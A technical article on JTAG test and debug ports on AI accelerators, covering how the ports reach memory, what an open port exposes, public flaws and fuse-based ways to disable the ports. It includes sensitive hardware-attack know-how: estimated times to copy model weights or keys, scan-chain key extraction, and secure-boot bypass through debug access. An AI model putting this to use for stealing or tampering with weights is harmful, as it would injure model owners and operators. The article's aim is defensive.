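# Locking JTAG Debug Ports on AI Accelerators After Manufacture

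## What a JTAG port is and how it reaches a chip's memory

A JTAG port is a set of four or five pins on a chip that engineers use to test the chip, find faults in the board around it and, on many designs, read and change what the chip holds in memory. It is named after the Joint Test Action Group, which devised it, and is formally called IEEE 1149.1, after the standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) first approved in 1990. Almost every complex chip has one, including AI accelerators, the GPUs, TPUs and similar chips that run the arithmetic of AI models. A working accelerator keeps a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, in memory packaged beside it. It also holds cryptographic keys and firmware, so people other than test engineers have reason to want access to the port.

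In the 1980s, manufacturers tested finished circuit boards on a bed of nails, a fixture whose metal probes touch contact points across the board. When chips moved to surface mounting, their contacts became too small for the probes to reach reliably. A European group took up the problem in 1985, North American members joined in 1986, and the group offered its design to the IEEE in 1988. The design builds the test points into the chips, as IEEE (2001) explains in a revised edition of the standard. A small storage cell sits next to each chip pin, and a serial line, which carries one bit at a time, connects the cells so that a tester can set and read every pin through a few wires.

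The latest edition of the JTAG standard is IEEE (2013), which became "Inactive-Reserved" in March 2024 because it had not been revised within ten years. Chipmakers still use it, and a revision is under way. The scope of the revision project, IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture*, includes "observing, modifying, or loading data inside an integrated circuit" during test, configuration or debugging. The 2001 scope mentioned only circuit activity during normal operation, so the new wording better reflects what engineers have long done through the port.

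### Signals, states and registers

The port has four mandatory signals. TCK is a clock, separate from the chip's own clocks, so a tester can move data in and out while the chip keeps running. TMS (test mode select) controls the port, TDI carries bits in, and TDO carries bits out. A fifth signal, TRST, resets the test circuitry. It is optional, and AMD's current Versal chips omit it, according to AMD's *JTAG Controller Interface Pins* (2026). On a board with many chips, TCK and TMS usually run to all of them in parallel, while each chip's TDO feeds the next chip's TDI, so one connector reaches the whole chain.

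Inside each chip, TCK and TMS feed the test access port (TAP) controller, a small circuit with 16 states. On each rising edge of TCK, the controller samples TMS, whose value (0 or 1) determines the next state. In Test-Logic-Reset, the test circuitry is disabled and the chip operates normally. In Run-Test/Idle, the controller waits or a self-test runs. The other 14 states form two matching sets of seven, one for instructions and one for data: select, capture, shift, first exit, pause, second exit, and update. The pause states exist because early test machines had to stop and fetch more test data from disk.

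If TMS stays at 1 for five clock edges, the controller enters Test-Logic-Reset from any state and remains there as long as TMS stays at 1. The standard also requires an unconnected TMS pin to read as 1, so when nothing is attached to the port, the controller resets within five clock edges and stays in reset.

One column serves the instruction register and the other serves the data registers. The instruction register holds a code of at least two bits that selects what the port does next and which data register is connected between TDI and TDO. Every compliant chip has a bypass register, a single bit that lets data pass quickly through to the next chip, and a boundary-scan register made of the cells beside the pins. Many chips also have an identification register with the maker's code and part number. Makers may add other data registers, and every use of the port other than pin testing developed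 from these.

A short scan shows how the parts work together. Suppose an engineer wants to read the signal levels on the pins of a running chip with a 4-bit instruction register and 200 boundary cells.

1. The controller starts in Run-Test/Idle. Four clock edges, with TMS at 1, 1, 0, 0, take it to the shift state of the instruction column. On the way, the register loads a fixed pattern ending in 01, which lets the tester detect a break in the chain.
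2. Four more edges push in the 4-bit code for the instruction named SAMPLE. On the fourth, TMS goes to 1 and the controller leaves the shift state.
3. The next edge brings the controller to the update state, where the new instruction takes effect. Until then the old one stays in force, so a half-loaded code never acts on the chip.
4. Three edges lead to the shift state of the data column. Along the way, the capture step copies the levels of all 200 pins into the boundary cells at once.
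5. Two hundred edges push those values out through TDO, one per edge, while 200 new bits enter through TDI behind them.
6. Two last edges return the controller to Run-Test/Idle.

The whole scan takes 214 clock edges, or about 21 microseconds at 10 MHz. Every other use of the port works the same way, with a different instruction and register.

### Public and private instructions

The standard requires every compliant chip to offer the public instructions BYPASS, SAMPLE, PRELOAD (which loads values into the boundary cells) and EXTEST (which drives those values out through the pins). The maker documents these four for its customers. It may also add private instructions for its own use in design checks, production tests and fault diagnosis. IEEE does not require the maker to document private instructions, but the maker must flag any code that could make the chip behave hazardously. Any unused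 instruction code must act as BYPASS.

"Private" JTAG instructions are undocumented, but the standard contains no check on who sends an instruction. *JTAG*, a 2014 e-book by Crouch and Dworak from the test-tool vendor ASSET InterTech, points out that outsiders can find undocumented functions by trial. Any barrier has to come from the chipmaker, who can restrict which instructions the chip accepts. According to AMD's *TAP Controller Instruction Availability* (2026), Versal chips, which combine processors, programmable logic and AI engines, accept only a base set of instructions at power-up. An extended set becomes available after an ordinary boot finishes. Under secure boot, in which the chip runs only firmware whose signature it has checked, the extended set stays unavailable until that firmware enables it.

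### Three levels of access

"JTAG access" can mean any of three different things, and much of the disagreement over locking the port depends on which one people mean.

Boundary scan lets a tester read and drive a chip's pins. To test a solder joint, the tester uses EXTEST to drive a 1 out of one chip and reads the input cell of the chip at the other end of the wire; a wrong value means a bad joint or a short circuit. Boundary scan does not show what the chip is computing, but a tester who controls the pins wired to a separate memory chip can reach its memory by operating it through those pins. Crouch and Dworak count this among the main worries for board makers, whose firmware is often stored in such a chip.

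Scan chains and built-in self-test reach a chip's internal state. A chip stores its working values in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit. For testing, designers add a mode that links the flip-flops into long shift registers called scan chains. A test machine shifts in a known pattern, runs the chip for one clock cycle, shifts out the result and compares it with the expected one. If the chip has been doing real work, shifting out its scan chains yields a snapshot of the values its flip-flops held. Built-in self-test is a circuit on the chip that generates its own test patterns, for example to check a block of memory. It usually reports faults rather than stored data, so it reveals less than a scan chain does.

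Two further standards apply to this inner layer. IEEE 1500, whose 2022 edition appears in IEEE Computer Society's *Test Technology Standards Committee*, defines a common way to test the separate blocks embedded in a large chip. IEEE 1687 covers how to access and control instruments embedded in a chip, such as self-test engines. A newer project, IEEE's *Standard for the Application of Interfaces and Controllers*, would let engineers reach IEEE 1687 instruments through other ports too, including the simple serial buses common on circuit boards. *A Survey on Security Threats and Countermeasures in IEEE Test Standards* notes that tests at the end of manufacturing and in the field depend heavily on this circuitry.

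Debug access lets someone outside the chip halt a processor on it and read or write registers and memory. Chipmakers build this access on top of IEEE 1149.1, which does not define it, by adding their own instruction. The instruction connects the port to a bridge onto the on-chip bus, the shared wiring that carries reads and writes between processors, memory and peripherals. The tester shifts in an address and a command, the bridge performs the read or write, and the tester shifts out the result.

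RISC-V's *Debug Transport Module (DTM) (non-ISA extension)*, part of the debug specification for an open processor architecture, calls the bridge between an external connection and the chip's debug hardware a debug transport module, and allows several on one chip. One might serve JTAG and another USB, so closing the JTAG pins may leave another way in. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, uses a scheme named CoreSight, in which a debug port leads to a set of access ports. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes how the RP2350 microcontroller divides them. Each processor has an access port that can read memory. A separate access port, for reset and power controls, stays reachable after the maker or owner turns processor debugging off, but it cannot access the bus. Each bus access, including a debugger's, also carries a mark for the secure or non-secure side of the chip.

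The RP2350 is a small, cheap chip, so its layout doesn't show how accelerators are laid out. The best public evidence on accelerators is the *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* (2023), from the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data-center hardware designs. It defines a common module for AI accelerators. It requires one JTAG connection, allows a second, and gives the purpose as "register dump, memory dump, debug access." It doesn't specify which memory, so a dump may or may not include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory inside the package that holds the weights during use. The contributors include AMD, Intel and Meta but not Nvidia, so the specification is weak evidence about Nvidia's own modules.

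### Fuses and the life of an accelerator

Chipmakers control all three levels with fuses, on-chip bits that they can set once and never reset. Depending on the design, programming a fuse uses a current to break a thin conductor or a voltage to break down an insulating layer. Fuses hold keys, identity numbers and security settings, and the chip reads them each time it starts.

Crouch and Dworak describe the simplest JTAG fuse, which cuts the TMS signal off from the TAP controller while a resistor inside the chip holds the line at 1. The controller then stays in Test-Logic-Reset permanently. On AMD's Versal chips, once the maker sets the JTAG-disable fuse, the port responds only to requests for its identification code, and nobody can undo the setting. Some chips also use fuses to record their stage of life and enable or disable functions accordingly.

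Those stages, and the people who want the port in each, run as follows for an accelerator.

| Stage | Who has the chip | Use of the port |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Chipmaker, foundry or test contractor | Scan chains and built-in test, to reject bad dies |
| Packaging and final test | Chipmaker or packaging contractor | The same tests, now with the HBM stacks attached |
| Board assembly | Module or board manufacturer | Boundary scan of solder joints |
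| Bring-up | Server maker, firmware engineers | Debug access, to get new firmware running |
| Data center | Operator | Register and memory dumps after a fault |
| Return | Chipmaker's failure analysts | All three levels |
| Resale or scrap | Reseller, recycler or an unknown buyer | No legitimate need in most cases |

A chip that passed its wafer test may fail on the board, and the factory then has to work out whether the chip, the solder or the test is at fault. eeNews Europe's *Revised IEEE 1149.1 JTAG standard should reduce IC design costs* describes an electronic chip ID, added in the 2013 edition of the standard, that lets engineers match a retest on the board with the original wafer results. They can do this only if the JTAG port still works after the chip is mounted on the board.

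Engineers in a data center can use a JTAG port without attaching a cable. A server board carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that manages the machine remotely. ASSET InterTech's *Microsoft Project Olympus Schematics and Embedded JTAG Run-Control* shows how the BMC on one Microsoft server design can drive the main processor's JTAG lines for debugging at scale. The Open Compute Project's (OCP) accelerator module also has a JTAG link to the BMC. Someone might therefore reach the port over a network, and OCP requires makers to disable debug functions that can read memory or alter a program "for remote access." Physical access or a cryptographically authorized token may reopen them, so a person at the machine may not need a token.

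When an accelerator fails in service, the operator returns it to its maker for analysis under a return merchandise authorization (RMA). The failure analysts want more access to the chip than anyone has had since it left the factory, and its fuses or flash may still hold a customer's keys. Other accelerators are never returned to the maker and end up on the second-hand market or with a recycler.

Makers usually blow a JTAG fuse right after final test, according to Crouch and Dworak. Tehranipoor (2018) notes in *JTAG Security and Trust* that some companies do it before the hardware leaves the factory. Board manufacturers, firmware engineers, operators and the maker's own failure analysts can then no longer use the port, but if the fuse is left intact, the port still works for everyone who later gets hold of the chip, including the buyer of a discarded one.

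## What an open port exposes on an AI accelerator

Someone who gets hold of an accelerator with a working, unlocked JTAG port can copy out model weights, keys or firmware. They can also change weights, firmware or security settings so that the machine no longer does what its owner expects. *IC Protection Against JTAG-Based Attacks* (Ren, Torres and colleagues, 2019) lists dumping a chip's data and controlling or modifying how it runs among the known attacks. What an attacker can do in practice depends on which level of access is open and how much data has to move. Breaking a locked port takes other techniques.

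### What each level gives an attacker

For an attacker who has only boundary scan, the most useful target is often the flash chip that stores firmware. Crouch and Dworak note that engineers often program flash and programmable logic chips through JTAG, so an outsider with the same equipment could copy or replace the firmware.

The method is slow because the tester has to refill every boundary cell to change a single pin. If the flash chip delivers one bit per clock pulse, reading each bit takes two scans, one to raise the flash chip's clock pin and one to lower it. With 200 cells and a 50 MHz test clock, copying a 16 MB flash chip takes about 17 minutes. With 2,000 cells, it takes nearly three hours.

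Replacing firmware through an open JTAG port should gain an attacker less than copying it. OCP requires accelerator modules to support secure boot, and a compliant module rejects an altered image and restores a known good copy. The attacker can still read the original firmware unless the maker encrypted it.

Scan chains can expose cryptographic keys and intermediate encryption results. A single signal, scan-enable, controls the shifting of data through the chains, as Da Rolt et al. (2014) explain in *Test Versus Security*. An attacker who controls that signal can interrupt an encryption partway and shift out the intermediate result. A cipher is only strong once all its rounds have run, so an early result can reveal the key.

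Ramesh Karri and co-authors simulated such an attack on DES, an old encryption standard, according to Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers*. They assumed the attacker had general timing diagrams from the chip's maker but didn't know the scan chain's layout. After working out the layout, the attacker needed three known inputs and about 42,000 clock cycles to recover the key, which takes less than a millisecond at 50 MHz.

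That was a simulation of a simple cipher, and designers can keep key registers out of the scan chains or clear them when the chip enters test mode. Scan chains are also a poor way to steal weights, because the weights sit in HBM and the flip-flops hold only the few that the chip is using. The bigger risk is leaking a key that protects the weights somewhere else, such as on the link between the accelerator and its server.

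*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, explains that an intruder on an unrestricted debug port can copy secrets out of "permitted memory regions" or plant code. On an accelerator, the maker decides which regions the debug bridge can reach. A bridge that reaches only a small management processor exposes that processor's firmware and keys, while one that also reaches the main memory bus exposes the weights, probably in readable form. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of ways to shield data from a machine's operator, notes that many prototypes without hardware support from the GPU's vendor leave data in GPU memory unencrypted.

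Debug access also bypasses secure boot, because the signature check happens at start-up and a debugger can change the firmware afterwards, in the memory it runs from. OCP wants makers to prevent any change to firmware after it is checked and before it is used, but an open debug port lets an attacker make one.

An attacker may not need a cable if another chip on the board is hostile. *Attacks and Defenses for JTAG* (Rosenfeld and Karri, 2010) analyzes attacks that become possible when chips share a JTAG chain. Since the chips share TCK and TMS, each one can tell when data is moving. A hostile chip can copy or change the bits it passes to chips further along. If it is near the end of the chain, it can also impersonate the chips before it, because their replies pass through it on the way back to the tester. It could substitute a false identity code or a passing test result.

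On an accelerator board, this matters most when the maker sends a secret along the chain, such as a firmware key or a password that reopens the port. The same problem exists inside a single chip, where designers often buy ready-made circuit blocks, or cores, from other companies. *Security-Aware SoC Test Access Mechanisms*, by Rosenfeld and Karri, proposes that the tester agree on a separate session key with each core. This gives most of the security of separate test wires for every core while keeping the cheaper shared wiring. Crouch and Dworak point out that each chip on a board has its own security, so a chain may combine chips with quite different protections.

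### Hours to copy, microseconds to change

JTAG moves one bit per clock cycle, so the time an attack takes depends mostly on how much data the attacker reads or writes. The times below are best cases for the attacker because they assume a 50 MHz clock and full debug access and count only the data bits. They apply equally to reading and writing.

| Target | Size | Time at 50 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit value | 32 bits | 0.6 microseconds |
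| A cryptographic key | 256 bits | 5 microseconds |
| A firmware image | 16 MB | 2.6 seconds |
| The memory of one accelerator | 80 GB | 3.6 hours |
| Eight such accelerators on one chain | 640 GB | 28 hours |

To change a single value, the attacker also has to send its address and a command, which brings the total to a few microseconds. Copying a whole memory takes longer than the table shows, since the debug bridge adds command bits and waiting time. Eighty gigabytes is the memory of one Nvidia H100, released in 2022, and newer accelerators hold more. HBM loses its contents without power, so the accelerator must stay on, with the model loaded, for the whole copy. Operators often spread a large model over many accelerators, in which case the attacker gets only part of it from one module.

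Someone who wants the weights therefore needs hours beside a running server, or a hidden device that can stay there, but a technician could tamper with the machine during a short maintenance visit. The port's low speed doesn't protect small secrets. A key takes about five microseconds to read, and a thief who has the key to an encrypted weights file can copy the file from storage instead of reading the weights from HBM.

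Tampering is quick, since rewriting a million 32-bit values takes well under a second on the same assumptions, but making it useful may take more work. Changing one weight at random might do nothing noticeable or might spoil the model's output. To make a model behave in a chosen way, an attacker would need to know how the weights are laid out in memory and would probably have to change many of them. The changes would be lost when the operator reloaded the model. A changed security setting might last only until the next reset, but it could give the attacker more access before then. If the debug port can program fuses, any damage done that way is permanent.

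### The rule for accelerator modules

These risks depend on whether accelerators have a port wired up. Version 1.5 of OCP's accelerator module specification, dated October 2021, already required a JTAG link to the BMC. The only other mandatory interface on its list is a simple serial management bus. UART, a serial console connection, is optional.

The same version contains OCP's rule against remote debugging, which covers register contents, memory and program flow. Under the rule's exception, these functions "should only be re-enabled via physical access or using cryptographically authorized tokens".

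This wording works well against an intruder who takes over the BMC through the network, because that intruder has no physical access and, unless a signing key has leaked, no valid token.

Anyone standing at the machine meets the first condition, which is physical access. Because the rule joins the two conditions with "or", a maker can comply with a port that reopens without cryptography when someone fits a jumper or plugs in a cable. A maker who requires a token from everyone also complies, and protects the module much better. The clause doesn't define physical access, and it uses "must" for disabling the functions but only "should" for how they reopen.

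Google, Meta and other large companies with guarded data centers helped write version 1.5, and a network intruder may well be the more likely threat for them. The rule is less useful to a company that rents space in someone else's building, and it does little to protect a module that is resold with secrets still in its flash.

OCP's March 2023 draft of version 2.0 keeps the JTAG requirement and repeats the debug rule word for word, but it raises the module's power limit from 700 to 1,000 watts and adds I3C, a newer serial bus, to the management interfaces. The last entry about management and security requirements in version 1.5's revision history dates from June 2020, before model weights became as valuable as they are now.

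### JTAG pins on server cards

Many accelerators and network cards plug into a server through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard slot for expansion cards. The PCIe connector reserves five pins for JTAG, and card makers choose whether to wire them up. Nvidia has wired them up on some of its BlueField cards and not on others. These cards add a processor to a network or storage card to handle data traffic for the server. They aren't AI accelerators, but data centers use them in the same racks as accelerators.

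For the BF1500 controller card, Nvidia lists working JTAG signals on the PCIe connector and a separate 10-pin CoreSight header for attaching a debugger. The header includes a line that resets the whole chip. On BlueField-3 cards, Nvidia marks all five JTAG pins on the PCIe connector "Not Connected".

If the pins are unconnected, a compromised server can't drive the card's JTAG port through the slot. An attacker has to reach the card and find another connection, which takes more time and is easier to notice. The port inside the chip may still work, however, and someone with the card on a workbench can look for its contacts. A visible header doesn't prove that the port is open, since the chip's fuses may block debug commands. The pin lists are therefore good evidence of how easily someone can reach the wires, but not of what the chip will accept.

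### Test ports inside the memory stack

The HBM that holds the weights has its own test ports. JEDEC's industry standard *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015) specifies two for each stack, a serial port based on IEEE 1500 and a direct-access port.

The IEEE 1500 port serves the whole stack, whereas each ordinary data channel can reach only its own share of the memory. Engineers use the port to check the connections between the memory and the accelerator, reroute a broken connection through a spare, read the device's identity, and read or set the registers that configure the memory (Patel, 2024, *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500*). In HBM3, standardized in 2022, the port also gives access to the results of the memory's background error checks, according to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*.

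None of these functions reads the stored data, and the port runs much more slowly than the memory itself, so it looks like a poor way to steal weights. It could still be used for sabotage, because wrong settings or rerouted connections would make the memory malfunction. JEDEC lets the accelerator hold the port in reset during normal operation, so makers can easily keep it off.

The IEEE 1500 port also lacks a TAP controller, as ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains, so other circuitry has to drive it. Synopsys' *Ensuring Testability of an Ultra Large Scale HBM-Based Multi-Die SoC* describes a Socionext chip for AI and high-performance computing that has four HBM stacks and places this circuitry on the main die. A test machine reaches the stacks through these circuits, which can also test the memory cells. An open JTAG port on a similar accelerator might give access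 to the same circuits.

The direct-access port is a more serious concern. It has its own contacts on the memory stack, with signals numbered 0 to 59 in JEDEC's layout, and it bypasses the main die. On the Socionext chip, it lets the memory vendor test and diagnose the memory cells even after packaging. To test a cell, a tester writes a value and reads it back, so in principle the port could also read weights. But a vendor's test mode may report only which cells failed, and the model would have to stay in memory while the tester took control.

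The package determines whether anyone could use the memory's direct-access port on a deployed accelerator. The maker can bring the port's signals out to contacts under the chip, as a test machine needs, and then either connect those contacts on the module or leave them unconnected. Newer memory still has the port. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* lists direct-access ports and a test engine from the memory vendor among the usual parts of an HBM base die, the bottom layer of the stack. A fuse that disables the accelerator's JTAG port would not by itself close a direct-access port with separate wires, so a maker who wants to shut off test access to the weights has to block both.

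### Public cases

No public report describes anyone using JTAG to steal from or tamper with a data-center accelerator. Surveys of attacks on AI hardware concentrate on other routes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) covers malicious circuits hidden in chips, leaks through side effects such as memory activity, and the interception of unencrypted PCIe traffic, which has let attackers with physical access to a GPU extract entire models. *SoK* (2024) covers attacks on memory, computing units and the connections between chips. It includes a demonstration on HBM of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in one part of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing a neighboring part.

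The lack of reported JTAG attacks is weak evidence that the ports are safe. Accelerators are expensive, makers publish little about their debug circuits, and a successful thief has no reason to announce it. In two well-documented cases, however, software reached debug functions inside a chip without using the JTAG pins.

Nvidia disclosed the case closest to AI accelerators in November 2021. Weak access controls let a user with elevated privileges use the debug mechanisms of a small microcontroller inside its GPUs. *CVE-2021-1088* (2021), an entry in the CVE Program's public catalog of security flaws, lists the Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing GPU generations as affected, along with several Tegra chips, which Nvidia makes for smaller devices. Nvidia sold Volta GPUs for data centers. The entry doesn't list Ampere, Nvidia's newest data-center generation at the time.

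The flaw scored 4.1 out of 10, a medium rating, because the attack was complex and required high privileges on the machine. The score reflects a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, so Nvidia treated the flaw as a risk of theft, not tampering. A related flaw, *CVE-2021-1105* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, let privileged users read debug registers while the chip was running.

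Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2021) advised customers to limit administrative and kernel access to trusted users. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, but it doesn't suit a cloud provider that rents out whole machines, because the renters normally get administrative rights.

The other case involved iPhones. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of the security company Kaspersky, analyzed Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign that began with an iMessage attachment and needed no action from the victim. The attackers first used software flaws to gain read and write access to the phone's physical memory, but a hardware protection still guarded the most sensitive parts of the operating system's memory. They bypassed it by writing to hardware registers that Apple's firmware doesn't use, which made the hardware write their data into the protected memory.

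The researchers traced the registers to the phone's GPU coprocessor and confirmed that one block of them consisted of CoreSight debug registers. They couldn't determine what the others were for, but guessed that Apple's engineers or factory used them for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included them by mistake. In January 2024 they added hardware researcher Hector Martin's finding that what had looked like a secret code protecting the feature was an ordinary error-correction code. They concluded from this that the feature writes directly to the chip's cache. Nobody has explained how the attackers learned to use it.

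The iPhone case shows that debug or test hardware left in a finished chip can be dangerous even when the attacker never touches the JTAG pins. It doesn't show that accelerators contain similar registers, because an iPhone's GPU coprocessor has little in common with a data-center accelerator. Apple's fix in iOS 16.6 blocked software from reaching the iPhone's registers, but they remain in the chips Apple had already sold.

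## The case for disabling the port permanently

The simplest way to secure a JTAG port is to disable it permanently before the chip reaches a customer. An attacker then has no key to steal, no unlock protocol to search for flaws, and no employee to bribe into approving an unlock request. The port also stays closed if the manufacturer goes out of business or stops issuing firmware updates, which matters for accelerators resold second-hand.

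A port that a fuse disables permanently needs far fewer parts than one that authorized engineers can reopen. Arm favors ports that can be reopened, and its *Securing the debug interface of your devices* (2022) lists what they require: a channel for a challenge and a response, a processor that runs the authentication firmware, and signals that switch debugging on or off in each processor core. A mistake in any of these could let an outsider in.

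Unlock keys can also put many chips at risk together. Digi, which builds computer modules around NXP processors, offers both key-locked and closed ports. It warns that if a customer gives every device the same key, or calculates each key from the serial number, one leak exposes every device. Separate random keys avoid this, but someone must then protect the database that stores them. If a blown fuse has permanently disabled the port, an attacker who gets past it, perhaps with a laser, opens only that chip and must repeat the attack on the next.

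### Who closes the port, and what the rules require

Some chip suppliers use fuses to disable the JTAG port on production parts, according to ASSET InterTech. ASSET doesn't name the suppliers, and accelerator makers publish little about their fuse settings, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is on AI hardware. AMD's Versal chips have both a fuse that permanently disables the port and a feature, described in AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026), that opens it in response to a signed message.

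*Disable Physical Development and Debugging Ports*, from the US nonprofit research organization MITRE, advises makers of embedded devices to disable debug ports in production units, preferably with fuses and ideally permanently. Removing the connector from the circuit board is not enough. If a maker still needs diagnostic access, MITRE recommends letting an authenticated administrator reopen the port.

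EN 303 645, a security standard for connected consumer products from the European standards body ETSI, does not require permanent closure. Its current wording, which ETSI (2025) quotes in a guide to the standard, requires debug interfaces to be "disabled or protected via a best practice authentication or access control mechanism," so a locked port complies. The testing company Kiwa (2024) quotes an earlier requirement, which ETSI has since withdrawn, that a physically accessible debug interface "shall be disabled in software." Even that requirement asked only for disabling in software, which is weaker than a fuse.

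The standard is also a poor fit for accelerators. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the current edition of EN 303 645, names JTAG as an example of a debug interface, but it covers devices that people typically use at home or wear. In a companion specification with the same title, ETSI explains that the provisions do not focus on attacks that need sustained physical access. Copying weights through a JTAG port would require such access.

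The *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) covers servers and lists graphics processors among their typical components. It comes from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government program that sets security requirements for commercial products. The profile requires that test and debug features not let anyone read or change user data after delivery. A vendor can meet this requirement by protecting the port with a credential, physically disconnecting it, or making it unavailable some other way.

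Permanently closing the port makes evaluation under NIAP's rule easier, though the rule doesn't require it. A product without test and debug functions complies by default, as does one whose test and debug functions cannot read or write arbitrary data. For other products, evaluators connect to the ports, try an invented credential if a port accepts credentials, and run every documented command that reads or writes.

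### Where the fuse cuts

The fuse on the TMS signal keeps the TAP controller in reset, which disables every JTAG function, even BYPASS. A chip drives its TDO pin only while it is shifting data, so a chip disabled this way also breaks any JTAG chain it shares with other chips. The board maker has to route the chain around the disabled chip or give up testing the others through that chain.

Other designs still accept a few instructions. The fuse on AMD's Versal chips leaves only the identification code readable. According to Efinix's *Security Feature*, the company's programmable logic chips still report their identification code and status after the JTAG fuse is blown, and still accept SAMPLE/PRELOAD and BYPASS. The JTAG chain keeps working and nobody can drive the chip's pins through the port, but an outsider can still read the signal levels on them.

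A more selective fuse can disable only debugging, since many chips keep the debug logic separate from the boundary-scan logic. AMD's *Debug via JTAG* (2025) describes the JTAG interface on Versal as two linked blocks. The debug access port reaches registers and memory, and the TAP handles boundary scan and device configuration.

Microchip's *Physical Prevention for JTAG Debug* shows how a maker can disable debug access while keeping boundary scan. The TMS, TCK and TDI lines run directly to the boundary-scan controller, and another path leads from them to the debug access port. When a customer programs the JTAGDIS field in the chip's one-time-programmable memory, the chip permanently blocks the path to the debug access port, but the boundary-scan controller still receives its signals.

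Digi gives its customers both options on modules built around NXP's i.MX8M Mini processor. The "disable-debug" setting blocks debugging but leaves boundary scan working, while "disable-jtag" blocks everything.

| Setting | What it blocks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse on TMS | All JTAG functions | Nothing |
| Digi, disable-jtag | All JTAG functions | Nothing |
| AMD Versal, JTAG-disable fuse | All other instructions | Identification code |
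| Efinix, JTAG fuse | All other instructions | Identification code, status, SAMPLE/PRELOAD, BYPASS |
| Digi, disable-debug | Debugging | Boundary scan |
| Microchip, JTAGDIS | Path to the debug access port | Boundary-scan controller |

A fuse may disable the JTAG port's external pins without disabling the functions behind them. In *JTAG Port Disable (Passive)* (2025), a guide to making tamper-resistant designs with its UltraScale programmable chips, AMD explains that the fuse disconnects the pins and connects the port to the chip's programmable logic instead. AMD considers this an effective barrier if the chip accepts only authenticated designs, or if the port needs to be closed only while the owner's design is loaded. Otherwise, an attacker might load a design that uses the port from inside the chip.

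The same limit applies to the two cases in which software reached debug functions without the JTAG pins, one on Nvidia GPUs and one on iPhones. Cutting the pins would have stopped neither. An accelerator maker who wants to close debug access permanently needs the fuse to switch off the debug logic itself, so that it rejects requests from software on the chip as well as from a cable.

### Making the setting permanent

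Blowing the fuse may not disable the port permanently. At start-up, many chips copy their fuse values into ordinary registers, called shadow registers, and the rest of the chip reads the copies instead of the fuses. This lets engineers try out a setting before making it permanent. But if software can still write to the shadow registers, it can re-enable the port even though the fuse is blown.

Digi warns that customers who choose a JTAG mode on its i.MX8M Mini modules must lock it in a separate step, or software can still override it through the shadow registers. Without the lock, the port is only as secure as the software on the device. This would be a serious gap on an accelerator module, because the JTAG link to the BMC would let an intruder who controlled both the accelerator's firmware and the BMC reopen the port and use it remotely.

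Some settings that disable JTAG look permanent but last only until a restart. Intel lets designers using its programmable chips disable JTAG until someone wipes the design or until the next power-on reset. It also offers an option that checks for a blown fuse. AMD's UltraScale chips have a temporary setting too, which takes effect only after the chip has loaded its configuration. Someone with physical access to the machine can cut the power and use the port before the setting takes effect again. Cutting the power erases the weights in HBM, but keys stored in fuses or flash survive.

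On Nvidia's Jetson modules, small AI computers for robots and other devices, early boot software locks the port once the owner has blown the production fuse. Nvidia's *Debugging on Jetson Platforms* includes a section on enabling JTAG on modules with that fuse blown, so the fuse doesn't close the port permanently. An older Jetson guide from Nvidia lists a separate fuse that the user has to set to disable JTAG. The Jetson guides don't show how Nvidia configures its data-center GPUs, but buyers can learn from them to ask whether a fuse or software keeps the port closed.

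JTAG is enabled by default on both the Jetson modules in the older guide and Digi's modules, so a device ships with an open port unless someone burns the fuse. An accelerator passes through a chipmaker, a module manufacturer and a server maker, and each could assume that another had burned it. A mistake in burning the fuse, however, is permanent. Nvidia's *Fuse Operations* calls fuse burning high-risk for that reason, and strongly recommends a trial run that checks the settings without programming the chip.

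### The loss of board test

The main objection to full closure is that it removes board testing along with debugging. ASSET InterTech, which sells JTAG test tools and so has an interest in open ports, calls this "unacceptable", but companies without that interest describe the same drawback. Intel notes that disabling JTAG removes a mode of attack but also eliminates boundary scan. Digi uses boundary scan in its own factory and warns that full closure could affect returns. For modules with NXP's i.MX6UL processor, Digi advises against full closure and recommends disabling only debugging, even for customers who want maximum security.

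Blowing the fuse late in production solves part of the problem. AMD suggests making it one of the last steps, after the factory has tested the board with boundary scan. An accelerator chip would then travel from the packaging plant to the module factory with its port open. It holds no customer's weights or keys at that point, so the main risks are tampering and theft of the maker's own firmware or keys. The chipmaker also has to trust the module factory to blow the fuse, or send someone to check.

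Late closure doesn't help when a board fails in service. A repair technician who suspects a cracked solder joint under the accelerator can no longer use boundary scan to find it. Closing only the debug path keeps that test available, but the operator still can't examine a faulty processor from outside, which is the larger loss when trying to explain a failure.

Closing only the debug path leaves boundary scan available, and the remaining exposure depends on the board. If a flash chip is wired to the accelerator's pins, an attacker can still use boundary scan to copy unencrypted firmware from it. The attacker cannot use the debug bridge to read weights from HBM or to change firmware in memory after the signature check, so closing the debug path protects against those two threats about as well as closing the whole port.

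A setting labeled "no debug" may not disable internal scan chains. ASSET's summary of the modes on NXP's i.MX6 processors lists test access as always available in "No Debug" mode. It counts scan and memory self-test as test features, except for the self-test modes that output memory contents. If a similar mode on an accelerator left internal scan working, an outsider might shift out keys that the chip was using. The maker would need to block internal scan separately and leave only the scan cells beside the pins accessible.

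### When permanent closure suits an accelerator

Permanently disabling the port is most attractive for accelerators that their owner cannot guard, such as those in a rented rack or a customer's building, where a thief or dishonest technician may have hours alone with the machine. Disabling it also suits an owner who plans to resell the hardware, because the port stays closed even if the buyer is the attacker.

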